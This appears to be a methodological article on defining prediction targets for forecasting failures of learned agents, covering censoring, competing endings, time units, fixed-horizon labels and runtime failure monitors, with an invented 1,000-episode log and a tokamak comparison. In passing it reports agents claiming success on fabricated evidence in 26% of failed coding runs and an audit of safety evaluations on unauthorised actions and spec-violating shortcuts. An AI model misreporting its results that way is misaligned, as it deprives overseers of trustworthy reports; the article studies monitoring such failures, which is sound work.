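# Choosing a prediction target before model selection when forecasting failures of learned agents

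## What an episode record must say about failure, other endings and time

Failure forecasting for learned agents means estimating, before or during a run, whether the run will go wrong and when. A learned agent is a program that acts in steps and whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. A language-model agent reads a task in ordinary language and works on it through tools such as a terminal or a web browser. A robot policy turns camera images and joint readings into movements, and a reinforcement-learning policy has learned by trial and error which actions earn reward. All of them work in episodes, where an episode is one run of an agent on one task, from its start until it ends or the record breaks off.

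Operators want forecasts so that they can halt a hopeless run, call in a person or decide how many steps to pay for. A forecast of failure can refer to several quantities: the probability of failing within the next ten steps, the rate of failure at step 30 among episodes still running by then, the share of all episodes that fail by step 40, the number of steps left before a failure, or a probability revised as the episode unfolds. The same data give a different number for each. A prediction target, which statisticians call an estimand, is the exact quantity that a forecast should equal, defined without reference to any model. The target has to be chosen before the model, because a model can be right or wrong only about a quantity that has already been defined.

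Every prediction target depends on which event the log records as the failure, which clock it uses to measure the time to failure, and how it records episodes that end in other ways. Benchmark code often sets all three by default, long before anyone considers forecasting.

### An invented log of 1,000 episodes

The invented log below holds 1,000 episodes of one agent, each with a budget of 40 steps divided into four blocks of ten. The log records every event at the end of its block, so a failure at step 13 appears at step 20. A failure in this log means that the episode stopped and an outside check found the task not done.

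| Steps (invented log) | At risk at the start | Failures | Successes | Still running at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1,000 | 50 | 150 | 800 |
| 11–20 | 800 | 80 | 240 | 480 |
| 21–30 | 480 | 72 | 168 | 240 |
| 31–40 | 240 | 48 | 72 | 120 |
| Total | | 250 | 630 | 120 |

The "at risk" column gives the size of the risk set, which is the group of episodes still running and under observation at a given step. The idea comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies times to death, relapse or breakdown. Cui's *From Risk Sets to Martingales* counts a subject that fails at a certain time as part of the risk set for that time and removes it only afterwards. In the paper's example, failures occur at times 1, 3 and 5, and the risk set just before them holds five, three and two subjects respectively. It shrinks from five to three because one subject failed and another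 dropped out of observation.

Statisticians call such a dropout censoring. The record stops while the episode could still have failed, so its outcome is unknown. After a competing ending, such as success or a safe stop, the failure in question can no longer occur. The 150 episodes that succeed in the first block of the invented log, for example, are known never to fail. Censored episodes and those with competing endings each leave the risk set and shrink the next denominator by one, so a log that states only how many episodes remain cannot be used to tell them apart later.

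### Which moment counts as the failure

A coding agent had to set up a website inside an existing repository. At step 2, its command to change into the repository's folder failed without any message, so the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6, it had committed itself to building the site in the wrong place. It then wrote page after page, and no error appeared until step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder it was working in was not a repository.

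The website case comes from *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studies command-line agents on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark whose tests check only the final state of the machine. The researchers marked up to three steps in each of 1,184 failed runs: the decisive error, which determined the eventual failure; the lock-in, after which they saw no correct recovery; and the first observable sign of trouble, if there was one. A language model drafted the annotations, and two people reviewed every failed run and settled the labels. In the website case, the three steps are 2, 6 and 23. On the blocks of the invented log, this failure would count in the first block if dated by the decisive error or the lock-in, and in the third if dated by the first observable sign.

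This was not unusual. Among failed runs, the median step was 7 for the decisive error, about 12 for lock-in and about 16 for the first observable sign, and the median run lasted 27 steps. The typical window for repair, measured from error to lock-in within each run, was only one step. This is shorter than the gap between the two medians because the median of the differences is not the difference of the medians. The window also varied widely, with three steps or more in 43.9% of failed runs and more than ten in 239 runs.

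Zhao and colleagues define lock-in empirically, to mean that they did not observe a recovery. They do not claim that recovery was impossible. To establish a true point of no recovery, an experimenter would have to restart the agent many times from the same state and see every attempt fail. Even then, the result would hold only for that agent rather than for the task in general.

Two other groups have built monitors using similar definitions. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of language-model agents. At each step, an auditor reads the run so far and chooses "continue" or "alarm". The event to be detected is also a decisive error. Formally, for a run that failed, it is the smallest step *k* such that some admissible correct turn at *k*, followed by a continuation the system could produce, would have ended in success. The paper also describes it in words as the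 earliest step whose error no later continuation can repair.

The formula and its gloss are not quite equivalent. If the first turn of a run was correct, keeping it satisfies the formula whenever the task was solvable from there, so the smallest *k* would be the first step of almost every run. The gloss adds the missing condition that the turn at *k* was wrong and its consequences were irreparable. But this makes the decisive error a point of no recovery by definition, whereas in the Terminal-Bench runs the two occurred at separate moments in 60.9% of cases.

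What a monitor learns depends more on the labels than on the formula. Zhang and colleagues obtained their labels in two ways. For some runs, they took a clean success, replaced one turn with a faulty one, let the system continue from there, and kept the result only if it failed. The step of the decisive error is then known by construction, although one failed continuation doesn't prove that every continuation would fail. For runs that had failed naturally, they used several language-model calls to propose a step and others to check whether the error existed, was substantive, was decisive and was the earliest. They accepted a proposal only if a majority of checkers each accepted all four points.

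Their trained auditor, a model of seven billion parameters, scored 66.4 on an F1 measure (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here out of 100) for naming the exact step, compared with 46.6 for the best general-purpose model in the comparison. It raised a false alarm on 2.4% of the safe runs, but those runs had passed a filter that removed any success with an invalid tool call or a turn that strayed from its sub-goal. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of the successful Terminal-Bench runs had recovered from at least one error. One would expect false alarms on successes like these, and the filter removes many of them from the test.

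Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, choose a more modest event for agents that operate websites, the first critical error that stays uncorrected in the rest of the observed run and is associated with the final failure. They state that the agent might still have recovered along some other path. An error counts as corrected only if the agent later changes strategy and makes real progress, so trying the same repair again does not count. A language model applies these rules after seeing the whole run. On 150 failed runs that people had also annotated, 80.0% of the model's chosen steps were within one step of the human choice. That is good agreement for this kind of judgement, but the typical repair window in the coding study is also only one step long.

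The same paper opens by asking how likely the overall task is to fail, given the run so far, but its monitor's target is the probability that a fatal error *has already happened* in a run that will fail. Pan and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that this is not the probability of the final outcome. If an episode is sound at step 5 and goes wrong at step 9, the monitor should give it a low score at step 5, whereas the opening question may call for a high one if the task is hard. Pan and colleagues also trained otherwise identical monitors on the two kinds of label and stopped every run whose score passed 0.5. The monitors trained on final-outcome labels stopped between 87.3% and 93.0% of the runs that would have succeeded, compared with 27.6% to 28.6% for those trained on error-based labels.

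The gap is large, and the paper attributes it to final-outcome labels marking sound early behaviour as failing. The threshold probably explains some of it too. Final-outcome labels turn every step of a failed run into a positive example, which raises scores generally, so they cross a fixed cut-off of 0.5 sooner. A user who wants the probability of eventual failure can reasonably train on final outcomes, but that is a different target and needs a different threshold.

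The choice of event also determines how much warning an alarm gives. Zhao and colleagues had a language model read partial runs and judge whether each had already locked in. It was right in 82% of the cases it flagged, but it found at most 28.8% of the runs that had locked in, and its median warning before lock-in was zero steps. The same alarms give much more warning of the end of the run, because agents rarely stop at lock-in. Those that kept repairing the wrong problem went on for a median of 21 steps after lock-in, while those that gave up did so after 2. An alarm that comes too late to save the task can still be used to avoid those remaining steps.

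A decisive error is labelled in hindsight, once the run's ending is known. If the budget runs out first and nobody knows how the episode would have ended, there is no failure to trace back, so the error label is missing too. The log must also record who decided that the task had failed. In 26% of the failed Terminal-Bench runs, the agent claimed success on fabricated evidence. If the same share applied to the invented log, a logger that relied on the agent's claims would count 65 of the 250 failures as successes and report a failure rate of 18.5% instead of the true 25.0%.

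### Which clock orders the episode

The invented log measures time in steps, but studies define a step differently, so equal step counts don't mean equal amounts of work. For the coding agents, a step was one turn with one piece of reasoning and one action. In the multi-agent study, it was a turn by any member of the team, so a planner handing a task to a programmer used a step before anyone touched the code.

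Tool calls are easier to count and closer to what the agent does to the world, but counting them misses the stretches in which an agent only reasons. Tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, track the monetary cost of an episode. *Aegis* (2025) shows how much the choice of unit can matter. Running out of turns or tokens accounted for 45% of failures in a set of retail tasks and 83% in a set of customer-relations tasks. In the retail set, the agents mostly ran out of turns, through long exchanges with the user and repeated look-ups. In the other set, they mostly ran out of tokens, because single tool calls returned very long outputs that the agent had to copy into the next call. An episode of this second kind seems to end early when measured in turns, even though it used its whole token allowance.

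Wall time, the time on an ordinary clock, is what a waiting user experiences, but it also depends on things unrelated to the agent's competence, such as server load. Several benchmarks set two kinds of limit at once. *RestoreBench* (2026), in which agents try to make the model of a failed power grid solvable again, allows ten manoeuvres and 2,400 seconds. An agent that needs five minutes per manoeuvre reaches the time limit after eight. If the target is failure within ten manoeuvres, the time limit censors that episode at the eighth, and a faster server would have changed the data. In *γ-Scape* (2026), a simulated world for mobile robots, every task has a limit in simulation time and some also limit the number of actions. One of the tested agents is held to its action limit or to thirty actions per unit of simulation time, whichever is smaller.

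A budget can also depend on the length of the task. In *DetourBench* (2026), each task gets one and a half times the number of accesses in its shortest solution, rounded up, so a task that needs 12 accesses has a budget of 18. This is fairer to long tasks, but by access 20 the risk set contains no short tasks. A rise in failures at that point may be due more to which tasks remain than to agents getting worse as the episode goes on. Cui states the usual condition for such data, which is that censoring must be independent of the event given the history that the model uses. With budgets of this kind, that history must include the task, or at least its length.

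The time a skilled person would need for a task is a common measure of its difficulty. This time stays the same throughout an episode, so researchers can use it to group tasks or as a known feature in a model, but it cannot show whether a failure came before or after a warning. That would require estimating how much of the human work the agent had completed at each step, which is a separate research problem.

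There is little reason to prefer one clock over all the others. The log should keep at least the step count, the tokens used and a time stamp for each step, because an analyst can seldom reconstruct a clock that was not recorded. The definition of the prediction target then specifies which clock to use.

### What else can end an episode

Success is the most common competing ending. The next most common is the safe stop, in which the agent reports that it cannot or should not finish, perhaps hands the matter to a person, and does nothing more. Whether a safe stop counts as a failure depends on the task and on what the operator fears. It rules out the danger for an operator worried about a deleted database, but it may be the event to forecast for one worried about unfinished work.

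*iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use a phone, sorts failed runs by how they stopped. A run that used all 50 steps is labelled "budget exhausted". A run that stopped earlier is labelled "premature stop" if it scored at least 0.67 on the rubric and "gave up" if it scored less. One agent found the right fare for a ride but stopped after 8 steps without pressing the final button. Another abandoned a planning task after 44 steps, with partial progress in three apps. A success rate counts both runs as failures, but the labels distinguish them, which is necessary for predicting when an agent is likely to stop or to act wrongly.

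Some episodes end because the equipment fails. *RestoreBench* has separate codes for success, an exhausted budget, a timeout, a model failure and a tool failure, although neither of the last two occurred in its experiments. *γ-Scape* reruns episodes after an infrastructure fault but not after a task failure. It also has a rule for ties, which most logs lack. If an agent reaches its goal on the action that uses up its limit, the episode counts as a success. In the invented log, a different tie rule could move episodes between the successes and the 120 left over at step 40.

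An exhausted budget is the hardest case to classify, because it can count as a failure, a missing value or a separate type of ending. In the invented log, "failure by step 40" has three different figures, depending on how one classifies the 120 episodes still running.

| Treatment of the 120 exhausted episodes (invented log) | Calculation | Failure by step 40 |
|---|---|---|
| They had not failed by step 40 | 250 / 1,000 | 25.0% |
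| They count as failures | 370 / 1,000 | 37.0% |
| They drop out of the data | 250 / 880 | 28.4% |

The first figure, which statisticians call the cumulative incidence, is the share of episodes in which the failure had occurred by step 40, with successes and unfinished runs kept in the denominator. The second is the share of tasks not completed within 40 steps, which is a valid measure of something different and misleads only if it is mislabeled. The third is hard to defend as a forecast because it gives the failure rate among episodes that will finish within the budget, and nobody knows at the start of an episode whether it will finish in time.

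Dropping the unfinished runs also assumes that they would have ended like the average finished run. The invented log gives reason to doubt this, because longer episodes failed more often. Failures made up 25% of the episodes that ended in each of the first two blocks, 30% in the third and 40% in the fourth. If the 120 unfinished runs ended in the same proportions as those in the fourth block, 48 more would fail, and the eventual failure rate would be 29.8%.

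Whether exhaustion is censoring depends on the deployment being forecast. If the tests stopped at 40 steps to save money but the deployed agent has no step limit, the 120 exhausted episodes are censored at step 40. They would have gone on to succeed or fail, but the log does not show which. The eventual failure rate is therefore between 25.0%, if none of them would have failed, and 37.0%, if all of them would have. A forecast made at step 35 for the next ten steps has the same problem, because the record ends at step 40.

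If the deployed agent instead has the same 40-step limit, no outcomes are missing. An episode stopped at step 40 leaves the user with an unfinished task, which is a separate ending from success or failure. The accurate summary of the invented log is then 63.0% success, 25.0% failure and 12.0% exhaustion. An operator who considers an unfinished task as bad as a wrong one can add the last two together, and should state this when defining the event.

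Censoring is harmless only if the reason an episode stopped gives no information about how it would have ended. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies this test to benchmark runs. A step budget passes most plausibly, because the evaluators set the limit in advance, without looking at how the agent was doing. Statisticians call this administrative censoring. A parser failure does not pass, because the run stops when the agent produces output that the software cannot execute, and an agent that does this is probably not doing well. The paper therefore does not count such runs as censored.

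Bouke (2026) points out in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* that an agent that knows its limit may act differently as the limit approaches, even when the budget is fixed in advance. Estimates up to that limit remain valid, but they do not apply to a different limit. In the invented log, 130 episodes have failed by step 20, a failure rate of 13.0%. This rate would also hold for an operator with a budget of 20 steps if the agents did not know their budget, but agents that knew they had only 20 steps might have hurried and failed at a different rate.

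Existing benchmarks do not agree on how to classify a run that exhausts its budget. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which tests whether embodied agents know when they have finished, scores an exhausted step budget as a failure to report. In *BAGEN* (2026), a study of whether agents can judge their remaining budget, the runs that "ultimately fail" are those in which the agent runs out of budget with the task unsolved. For forecasting the time of failure, this definition places every failure on the last step of the budget, although the task can become hopeless much earlier. For example, in Sokoban, a puzzle that is one of the study's environments, a box pushed into a corner can never be moved out.

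The number of failure events to learn from can depend almost entirely on how the record codes an exhausted budget. *DetourBench* reports 99 failures, of which 95 used up the access budget. Coding those 95 as censored would leave only four failures. Most of the accesses they used were valid and not repeats, so many of these agents may have been searching sensibly when the budget ran out. The benchmark did not vary the budget, so we can't tell how many would have finished with a larger one.

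Reinforcement learning researchers faced the same problem in training and have largely settled it. A learning agent estimates the value of a situation by adding the reward it just received to the estimated value of what comes next. That second term should be zero at a true ending, where nothing comes next, but not at a time limit, where the world would have continued. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) showed the effect of confusing the two in a grid world with two goals, one worth more than the other. An agent that kept the second term when time ran out learned to always go for the more valuable goal, which is the best policy without a time limit. The standard agent, which set the term to zero, did not learn this policy. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still keeps the term at time limits and calls this standard practice.

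Researchers who study finished runs have a reason to discard the rest, since an annotator cannot explain a failure that the record does not contain. Zhao and colleagues started with 5,040 possible runs and dropped 1,197 that ended abnormally or did not complete, mostly because of the infrastructure. They warn that leaving out timeouts and incomplete runs may bias the results. This is tolerable in a study of how failures unfold, but anyone who used the remaining sample's failure rate (1,184 out of 1,794) to forecast new runs would repeat the 28.4% mistake on real data.

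### An audit of 102 agent-safety evaluations

Only Bouke has so far counted how often published evaluations record enough to avoid these errors. His audit covers evaluations dated from January 2025 to 26 September 2026 in which an agent acts over more than one step. Each had to measure at least one of unauthorised action, stopping on an infeasible task, shortcuts that violate the specification, an exhausted budget or persistence. He searched preprint listings, conference proceedings and the publications of developers and safety institutes, followed citations in both directions, and stopped after two consecutive rounds of queries added nothing. For each of the resulting 102 evaluations, he filled in a fixed form on the unit of an attempt, the budget, the endings that the evaluators coded and the data that they released.

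Seventy-nine of the 102 evaluations did not separate budget exhaustion from failure, while ten separated them fully and ten in part. For the 79, an outsider cannot compute the table of three percentages above, because counts like the 250 and the 120 are reported as a single number. Only 26 evaluations treated safe stopping as what Bouke calls a first-class outcome, an ending with its own code and standing, and 58 did not code it at all. Even after he reduced the wording to a common vocabulary, the evaluations used 17 different units of attempt, from a tool call to a minute of wall time. Ninety did not report whether the agent knew its budget. Step-by-step records were fully available for 20 evaluations and partly for 6, and none of these met every condition for estimating how the competing endings build up over time.

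The counts are less reliable than they look. One auditor did the main extraction. A second person, working blind, re-coded a sample of 30 evaluations and agreed with him only half the time on the attempt unit and 73% to 77% of the time on whether exhaustion was distinct from failure. A third pass settled 50 evaluations from the original documents, but the other 52 rest on a single reading. The figure of 17 units depends on the field with the worst agreement, so it is best read as "many". Bouke also built the questions around his own statistical model. The corpus consists of safety evaluations, so the shares may not hold for ordinary benchmarks of skill.

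He also gives ranges for resolving the partial and undetermined answers the other way. The number that merge exhaustion with failure then rises from 79 to 90, and the number with first-class safe stopping from 26 to 38. The first range extends only upward, but the true number could also be below 79. The audit recorded a distinction as absent when the publication did not mention it, and some teams will have kept exhausted runs separate in their files without reporting it. A reader who has only the publication cannot separate exhausted runs from failures in either case.

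The audit proposes a step-level record, most of which would be useful to anyone forecasting failures. Each attempt gets a row with identifiers for the episode and its task, the attempt's number in a stated unit, the budget, whether the agent knew the budget, and what happened. The row also records whether the agent tried to stop and whether the software let it. Each episode ends with either one terminal event or a mark showing that the budget cut it off. In the invented log, 880 episodes would end with a terminal event and 120 with the mark. Two additions would address the problems with the event itself. One is the name of whoever judged the outcome. The other is a separate column for the step of the decisive error, where annotators have traced one, so that this earlier step never overwrites the step of the event.

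## Failure within a fixed number of steps

An operator with a person on call may want to know, at step 30 of a run, whether the agent will fail within the next ten steps. The target that answers this is the fixed-horizon risk, which is the probability that the failure occurs within *w* steps of the forecast and before any other ending, given the record up to that point. If the forecast comes at step *s* and the episode ends at step *T*, then

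risk(*s*, *w*) = P(*s* < *T* ≤ *s* + *w*, and the ending is a failure | *T* > *s*, history up to *s*).

The probability of failure within a fixed number of steps, forecast at step *s* = 0, is one point on the cumulative incidence curve. If an operator repeats the forecast at later steps, each result is a landmark risk.

The definition needs more than a choice of *w*. *Risk-based decision making* (Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues, 2023) lists what a target must specify when it informs a medical choice such as whether to perform a caesarean section: the population, the times when someone will use the forecast, the interventions assumed, the outcome and its horizon, and the information available. The assumed interventions are easy to forget. A patient can appear to be at low risk because similar patients received a treatment that lowered their risk, and a run can appear safe because operators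 rescued similar runs earlier. Nobody intervened in the invented log, so its risks are those of an agent left alone.

### Positive, negative and unknown labels

A model learns this target from labelled examples, one for each point in a past episode where someone could have made a forecast. The label is positive if the failure occurred within the window. It is negative if the episode was still running when the window closed, or if it had already ended some other way, such as in success. It is unknown if the record ends within the window while the episode was still running.

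With a ten-step window, every label can be determined from the invented log. The risks of failure within the next ten steps, measured at steps 0, 10, 20 and 30, are 50/1,000, 80/800, 72/480 and 48/240, or 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. Successes count as negatives and stay in the denominators.

A 20-step forecast issued at step 30 is harder because its window runs to step 50, but the log stops at step 40. Of the 240 episodes still running at step 30, 48 fail and 72 succeed by step 40, and the budget cuts off the other 120 before the window ends.

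| Treatment of the 120 cut episodes (invented log) | Calculation | Failure in steps 31–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Label them negative | 48 / 240 | 20% |
| Drop them | 48 / 120 | 40% |
| Assume that all would have failed | 168 / 240 | 70% |

From the data alone, the risk could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. There is no evidence in the log for preferring the 40% estimate, which is based only on episodes that finished within the budget.

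The 20% is correct if the deployed agent has the same 40-step budget. If the deployed agent may run to step 50, labeling the episodes cut off at step 40 as negative will train the model to predict no failure around that step.

A simple remedy is to keep every episode but discard forecast points whose window extends past the budget. With a 20-step window and a 40-step budget, this leaves only forecasts issued at step 20 or earlier for training. At step 20, for example, 120 of the 480 episodes still running fail within the window, a risk of 25%. The rule depends only on the budget, so it does not favour episodes that finish quickly. However, the model has no training examples from the second half of the budget.

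### Weighting the episodes that stayed under observation

Inverse-probability-of-censoring weights make it possible to keep those later forecasts, because episodes that stayed under observation count more to represent similar ones whose records stopped. Each episode with a settled label counts 1/*G* times, where *G* is the estimated probability that the record would still be running when the label was settled. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018) explains the usual way to get *G*, which is to use the Kaplan–Meier estimator with the roles swapped so that censoring is the event. This estimator multiplies together the shares of cases that get through each successive step. *G* falls over time, so later observations get larger weights, which makes up for their scarcity.

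Suppose a coin toss had given half of the episodes in the invented log a budget of 60 steps. Of the 120 episodes running at step 40, 60 stop there and 60 continue. Of the 60 that continue, 15 fail by step 50. The other 45 have succeeded or are still running at step 50, so their labels are negative. *G* is 1 up to step 40 and 0.5 after it, so the 48 early failures count once and the 15 late ones twice. The estimated risk is (48 + 30)/240, or 32.5%. Dropping the 60 episodes that stopped at step 40 would have given 63/180, or 35%, and labelling them negative would have given 63/240, or about 26%.

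No episode in the original log had more than 40 steps, so *G* is zero beyond step 40 and 1/*G* is undefined. Weighting cannot fill in steps 41 to 50 because no observed episode reached them. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) treats every agent still going at step 20 as censored there, so weights could not extend a forecast from its data past that step.

Varying the budget helps only if the variation is unrelated to the task. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2019) shows that a score with these weights is no longer valid when the censoring time can be worked out from the model's inputs. This is the case in *DetourBench*, where the budget depends on the length of the task. A task with a budget of 18 accesses has no counterpart of the same length with a budget of 30, so there is no comparable episode that continues past the eighteenth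 access.

Censoring can also depend on how the run is going, as when an operator stops runs that look hopeless. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) points out that the Kaplan–Meier estimate of *G* can then be biased. Estimating *G* from each run's features helps, but the model for *G* may be wrong, and nobody may have recorded why a run was stopped.

### How long the window should be

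The prediction window must be longer than the lead time, which is the notice a response needs in order to work. If a person needs five steps to take over from an agent, a five-step window marks as positive only moments when it is already too late. A longer window also includes moments when the person could still prevent the failure, so the model can learn what those look like.

A long window adds positive examples that contain no sign of trouble yet. In the failed coding runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, the median step of the first observable sign and the median final step were about eleven steps apart, so a much longer window makes many moments positive before any sign is observable. In the invented log, lengthening the window at step 0 from 10 steps to 40 raises the number of positives from 50 to 250 by adding runs that fail after the first 10 steps.

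Pan and colleagues' objection to labelling sound early steps as failing does not hold when the target is a probability. If a quarter of the episodes that look alike go on to fail, the model should be trained on one positive label for every three negative ones. But a model needs more data to learn from such a mixture, and its forecast may give little information about the particular run.

The whole-run label, which marks every moment of a failed run as positive, is a window with no end. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes this kind of trajectory classification as common in work on agents. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), for example, trains turn-by-turn failure alerts from whole-run labels alone. Because the window has no end, a monitor can do well just by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty* cites a predictor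 that used only fixed properties of the task, before the agent had taken a step, and reached an AUROC of 0.841 on a set of software-repair tasks. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one that did not fail. Reported AUROCs for systems that watch the run are in the same range.

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network to predict whether a language-model agent's run would end in failure within *H* further steps. They tested several values of *H*, including no limit, on four benchmarks, and set alarm thresholds to allow false alarms on a nominal 10% of successful runs. Longer windows always brought earlier warnings, but they did not always catch more failures. The share of failed runs caught rose gradually with *H* on WebArena, where agents operate websites. It fell across all the finite windows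 on SkillsBench, and at the longest finite windows on τ²-Bench, where agents serve customers. Huang and colleagues attribute the falls to noisier labels, which make a threshold harder to set.

If running out of steps counts as a failure, a window that ends at the step budget needs extra care. In the invented log, counting it this way makes 168 of the 240 ten-step labels at step 30 positive. A model could then forecast a 70% risk from the step count alone.

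The window used to assign positive labels in training is also separate from the lead time used in evaluation, which is how early an alarm must come to count as in time. Huang and colleagues state that their horizon does not guarantee advance warning. A model trained with a 20-step window may give its first alarm two steps before the failure, which an evaluation with a five-step lead time should count as a miss. The two numbers don't have to match, since the longer window may train a better model for the shorter deadline.

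### Smoothing the edge of the window

A hard label switches from negative to positive when the failure is *w* steps away, even if nothing else in the episode changes at that step. *Temporal Label Smoothing for Early Event Prediction* (Yèche, Pace and colleagues, 2022) studied this in intensive care records. A network trained on hard labels missed more of the positive time steps the further they were from the event, and it did worst near the edge of the window.

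Temporal label smoothing replaces the jump with a slope. The label is 1 if the failure is at most *h*min away and 0 if it is at least *h*max away. In between, with τ for the time left and *D* for the difference between the two bounds, it is

*q*(τ) = (e^(−γ(τ − *h*min)) − e^(−γ*D*)) / (1 − e^(−γ*D*)),

where γ controls how fast the label falls. With bounds of 40 and 120 milliseconds and γ at 0.025 per millisecond, a failure 80 milliseconds away gets a label of 0.27.

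A model trained on these labels estimates a weighted average of the failure risks at all horizons between the two bounds, rather than the risk at one horizon. For example, suppose one situation has a 27% chance of failure within 40 milliseconds and otherwise no failure, while in another, failure is certain at exactly 80 milliseconds. Both have an average label of 0.27, but the risk within 40 milliseconds is 27% in the first and zero in the second, and the risk within 120 milliseconds is 27% in the first and 100% in the second. The model's output is good enough for ranking episodes or setting off an alarm, but it misleads an operator who reads it as the probability of failure at one horizon and weighs it against the drawbacks of halting a run.

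Yèche and colleagues got better alarms by smoothing the labels. Their main task was to predict circulatory failure within 12 hours, and they set the alarm threshold so that half of the flagged moments were correct. The model trained on smoothed labels caught 92.5% of the events, compared with 82.8% for hard labels and 89.1% for landmarking, a method from survival analysis. Ranking improved much less. The area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well scores put rare positives above negatives, rose from 39.1 to 40.6 out of 100.

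### A comparison of targets on plasma discharges

The most direct comparison of these targets comes from nuclear fusion. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. Each run, called a discharge, ends either normally or in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma that can damage the machine. In *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms*, Koshizuka and Yaguchi (2026) used databases of 4,510 discharges from Alcator C-Mod (21.6% disruptive), 8,608 from DIII-D (14.5%) and 14,347 from EAST (31.4%). They excluded records with missing signals or unsuitable lengths before training.

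They compared seven predictors. A convolutional network learned the whole-run label. Two full survival models, Deep Survival Machines and a deep version of the Cox model, learned the distribution of the time to disruption. A truncated survival model learned when a disruption would come, but only within a horizon. Its objective comes from *Dynamic Survival Analysis for Early Event Prediction* (2024), which keeps the timing so that an alarm system can prioritize the most imminent events. The other three predictors learned fixed-horizon labels. A random forest and a neural network used hard labels, and another neural network used smoothed labels. All the neural networks except the whole-run classifier used the same design to process the measurements.

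The main test required 40 milliseconds of notice, based on the time needed to activate the protection system of ITER, a large tokamak under construction. The ranking measure used the highest score each disruptive discharge had reached by that deadline and the highest score in each normal discharge's whole record. The area under the precision–recall curve measured how well these scores separated the two groups. For the alarm measure, the researchers set each threshold on separate data so that about 1% of normal discharges would raise an alarm. They then calculated the F1 score, which combines the share of disruptions flagged in time with the share of alarms that were useful. The table gives averages over three training runs with different random seeds.

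| Target and model (ranking / alarm F1) | C-Mod | DIII-D | EAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-run label | 0.430 / 0.162 | 0.302 / 0.129 | 0.613 / 0.385 |
| Deep Survival Machines | 0.581 / 0.139 | 0.731 / 0.220 | 0.850 / 0.272 |
| Deep Cox model | 0.562 / 0.162 | 0.725 / 0.151 | 0.922 / 0.407 |
| Truncated survival model | 0.600 / 0.118 | 0.642 / 0.189 | 0.931 / 0.350 |
| Hard label, random forest | 0.722 / 0.308 | 0.807 / 0.311 | 0.907 / 0.286 |
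| Hard label, neural network | 0.691 / 0.197 | 0.686 / 0.044 | 0.939 / 0.479 |
| Smoothed label, neural network | 0.696 / 0.278 | 0.819 / 0.384 | 0.975 / 0.781 |

The smoothed label beat both full survival models on every machine and on both measures. It ranked first on DIII-D and EAST, while the random forest was slightly ahead on C-Mod, by a margin too small to show which was better. Koshizuka and Yaguchi conclude that, for alarms, learning the risk within a horizon directly is better than modeling the whole time to disruption. One explanation is that most moments in a long record are far from the event, so much of a survival model's training goes toward fitting times that it can hardly predict. Yèche and colleagues also give this explanation for their own results.

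The table does not show that a fixed horizon is enough on its own. On DIII-D, the neural network with hard labels had the worst alarms and ranked discharges worse than either full survival model. The random forest did well with hard labels, but it also used different inputs. The evidence for smoothing the labels is stronger, because the researchers changed only the label. Smoothed labels gave a higher F1 than hard labels placed at either bound on all three machines, but they did not improve the ranking on C-Mod.

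Variation between seeds weakens even the alarm results. On DIII-D, the smoothed method had F1 scores of 0.098, 0.441 and 0.613, although its ranking score varied only between 0.773 and 0.865. On its worst seed, it scored below the average of every other method except the network with hard labels. Some of this instability comes from the thresholds, which the researchers had to set on fewer than 1,200 discharges. Their confidence intervals treat the three trained versions as fixed, so they exclude the variation between seeds. The researchers also chose the smoothed method from 22 configurations, compared with four to 18 for the methods they tuned separately.

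The best training windows were longer than the deadline. For a deadline of 40 milliseconds, the selected slopes ran from 40 to 120 milliseconds on DIII-D, from 120 to 240 on EAST and from 240 to 360 on C-Mod. The order of the methods changed when the deadline was 300 milliseconds. The deep Cox model then had ranking scores of 0.770 on EAST and 0.504 on DIII-D, compared with 0.403 and 0.315 for the smoothed method. The researchers had selected these models for the shorter deadline, but even with an upper bound of 360 milliseconds, no smoothed model scored above 0.50 on any machine. An operator who needs long notice, or does not yet know how much notice a response will need, has reason to consider a survival model.

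The methods also estimated different things. The two full survival models counted a normal end as censoring, so they estimated the time to disruption for a discharge that continued. The fixed-horizon models treated a normal end as final and gave every moment before it a negative label. In the invented log, a 20-step forecast at step 20 gives a risk of 25% if success is final and 32% if success counts as censoring (1 − (1 − 72/480) × (1 − 48/240)). The 32% is the risk for an imaginary agent that keeps working after it has finished its task and goes on failing at the same rate as the others. The difference in target may therefore explain part of the gap between the methods. It probably does not explain all of it, because the truncated survival model also treated a normal end as final, and on every machine the alarms of at least one full survival model were as good or better.

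### The gap for learned agents

Plasma discharges give physical warning signs, which a handful of sensors measure at intervals of milliseconds, whereas a language-model agent can go wrong in a single turn without any visible error. No published study appears to compare full survival models with fixed-horizon labels on agent episodes. Huang and colleagues come closest for language-model agents, but they varied only the window length and compared their method with other classifiers and with detectors of unusual logs.

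The nearest work on robots is *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, by Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026). They trained a small monitor on the internal signals of robot policies and tried four ways of labelling failed runs. One was a fixed-horizon label, which marked steps as positive only within a window before the visible failure. Another marked every step up to the failure as positive and discarded the steps after it. On LIBERO-X, a set of simulated handling tasks, this scheme gave better early detection than the other three.

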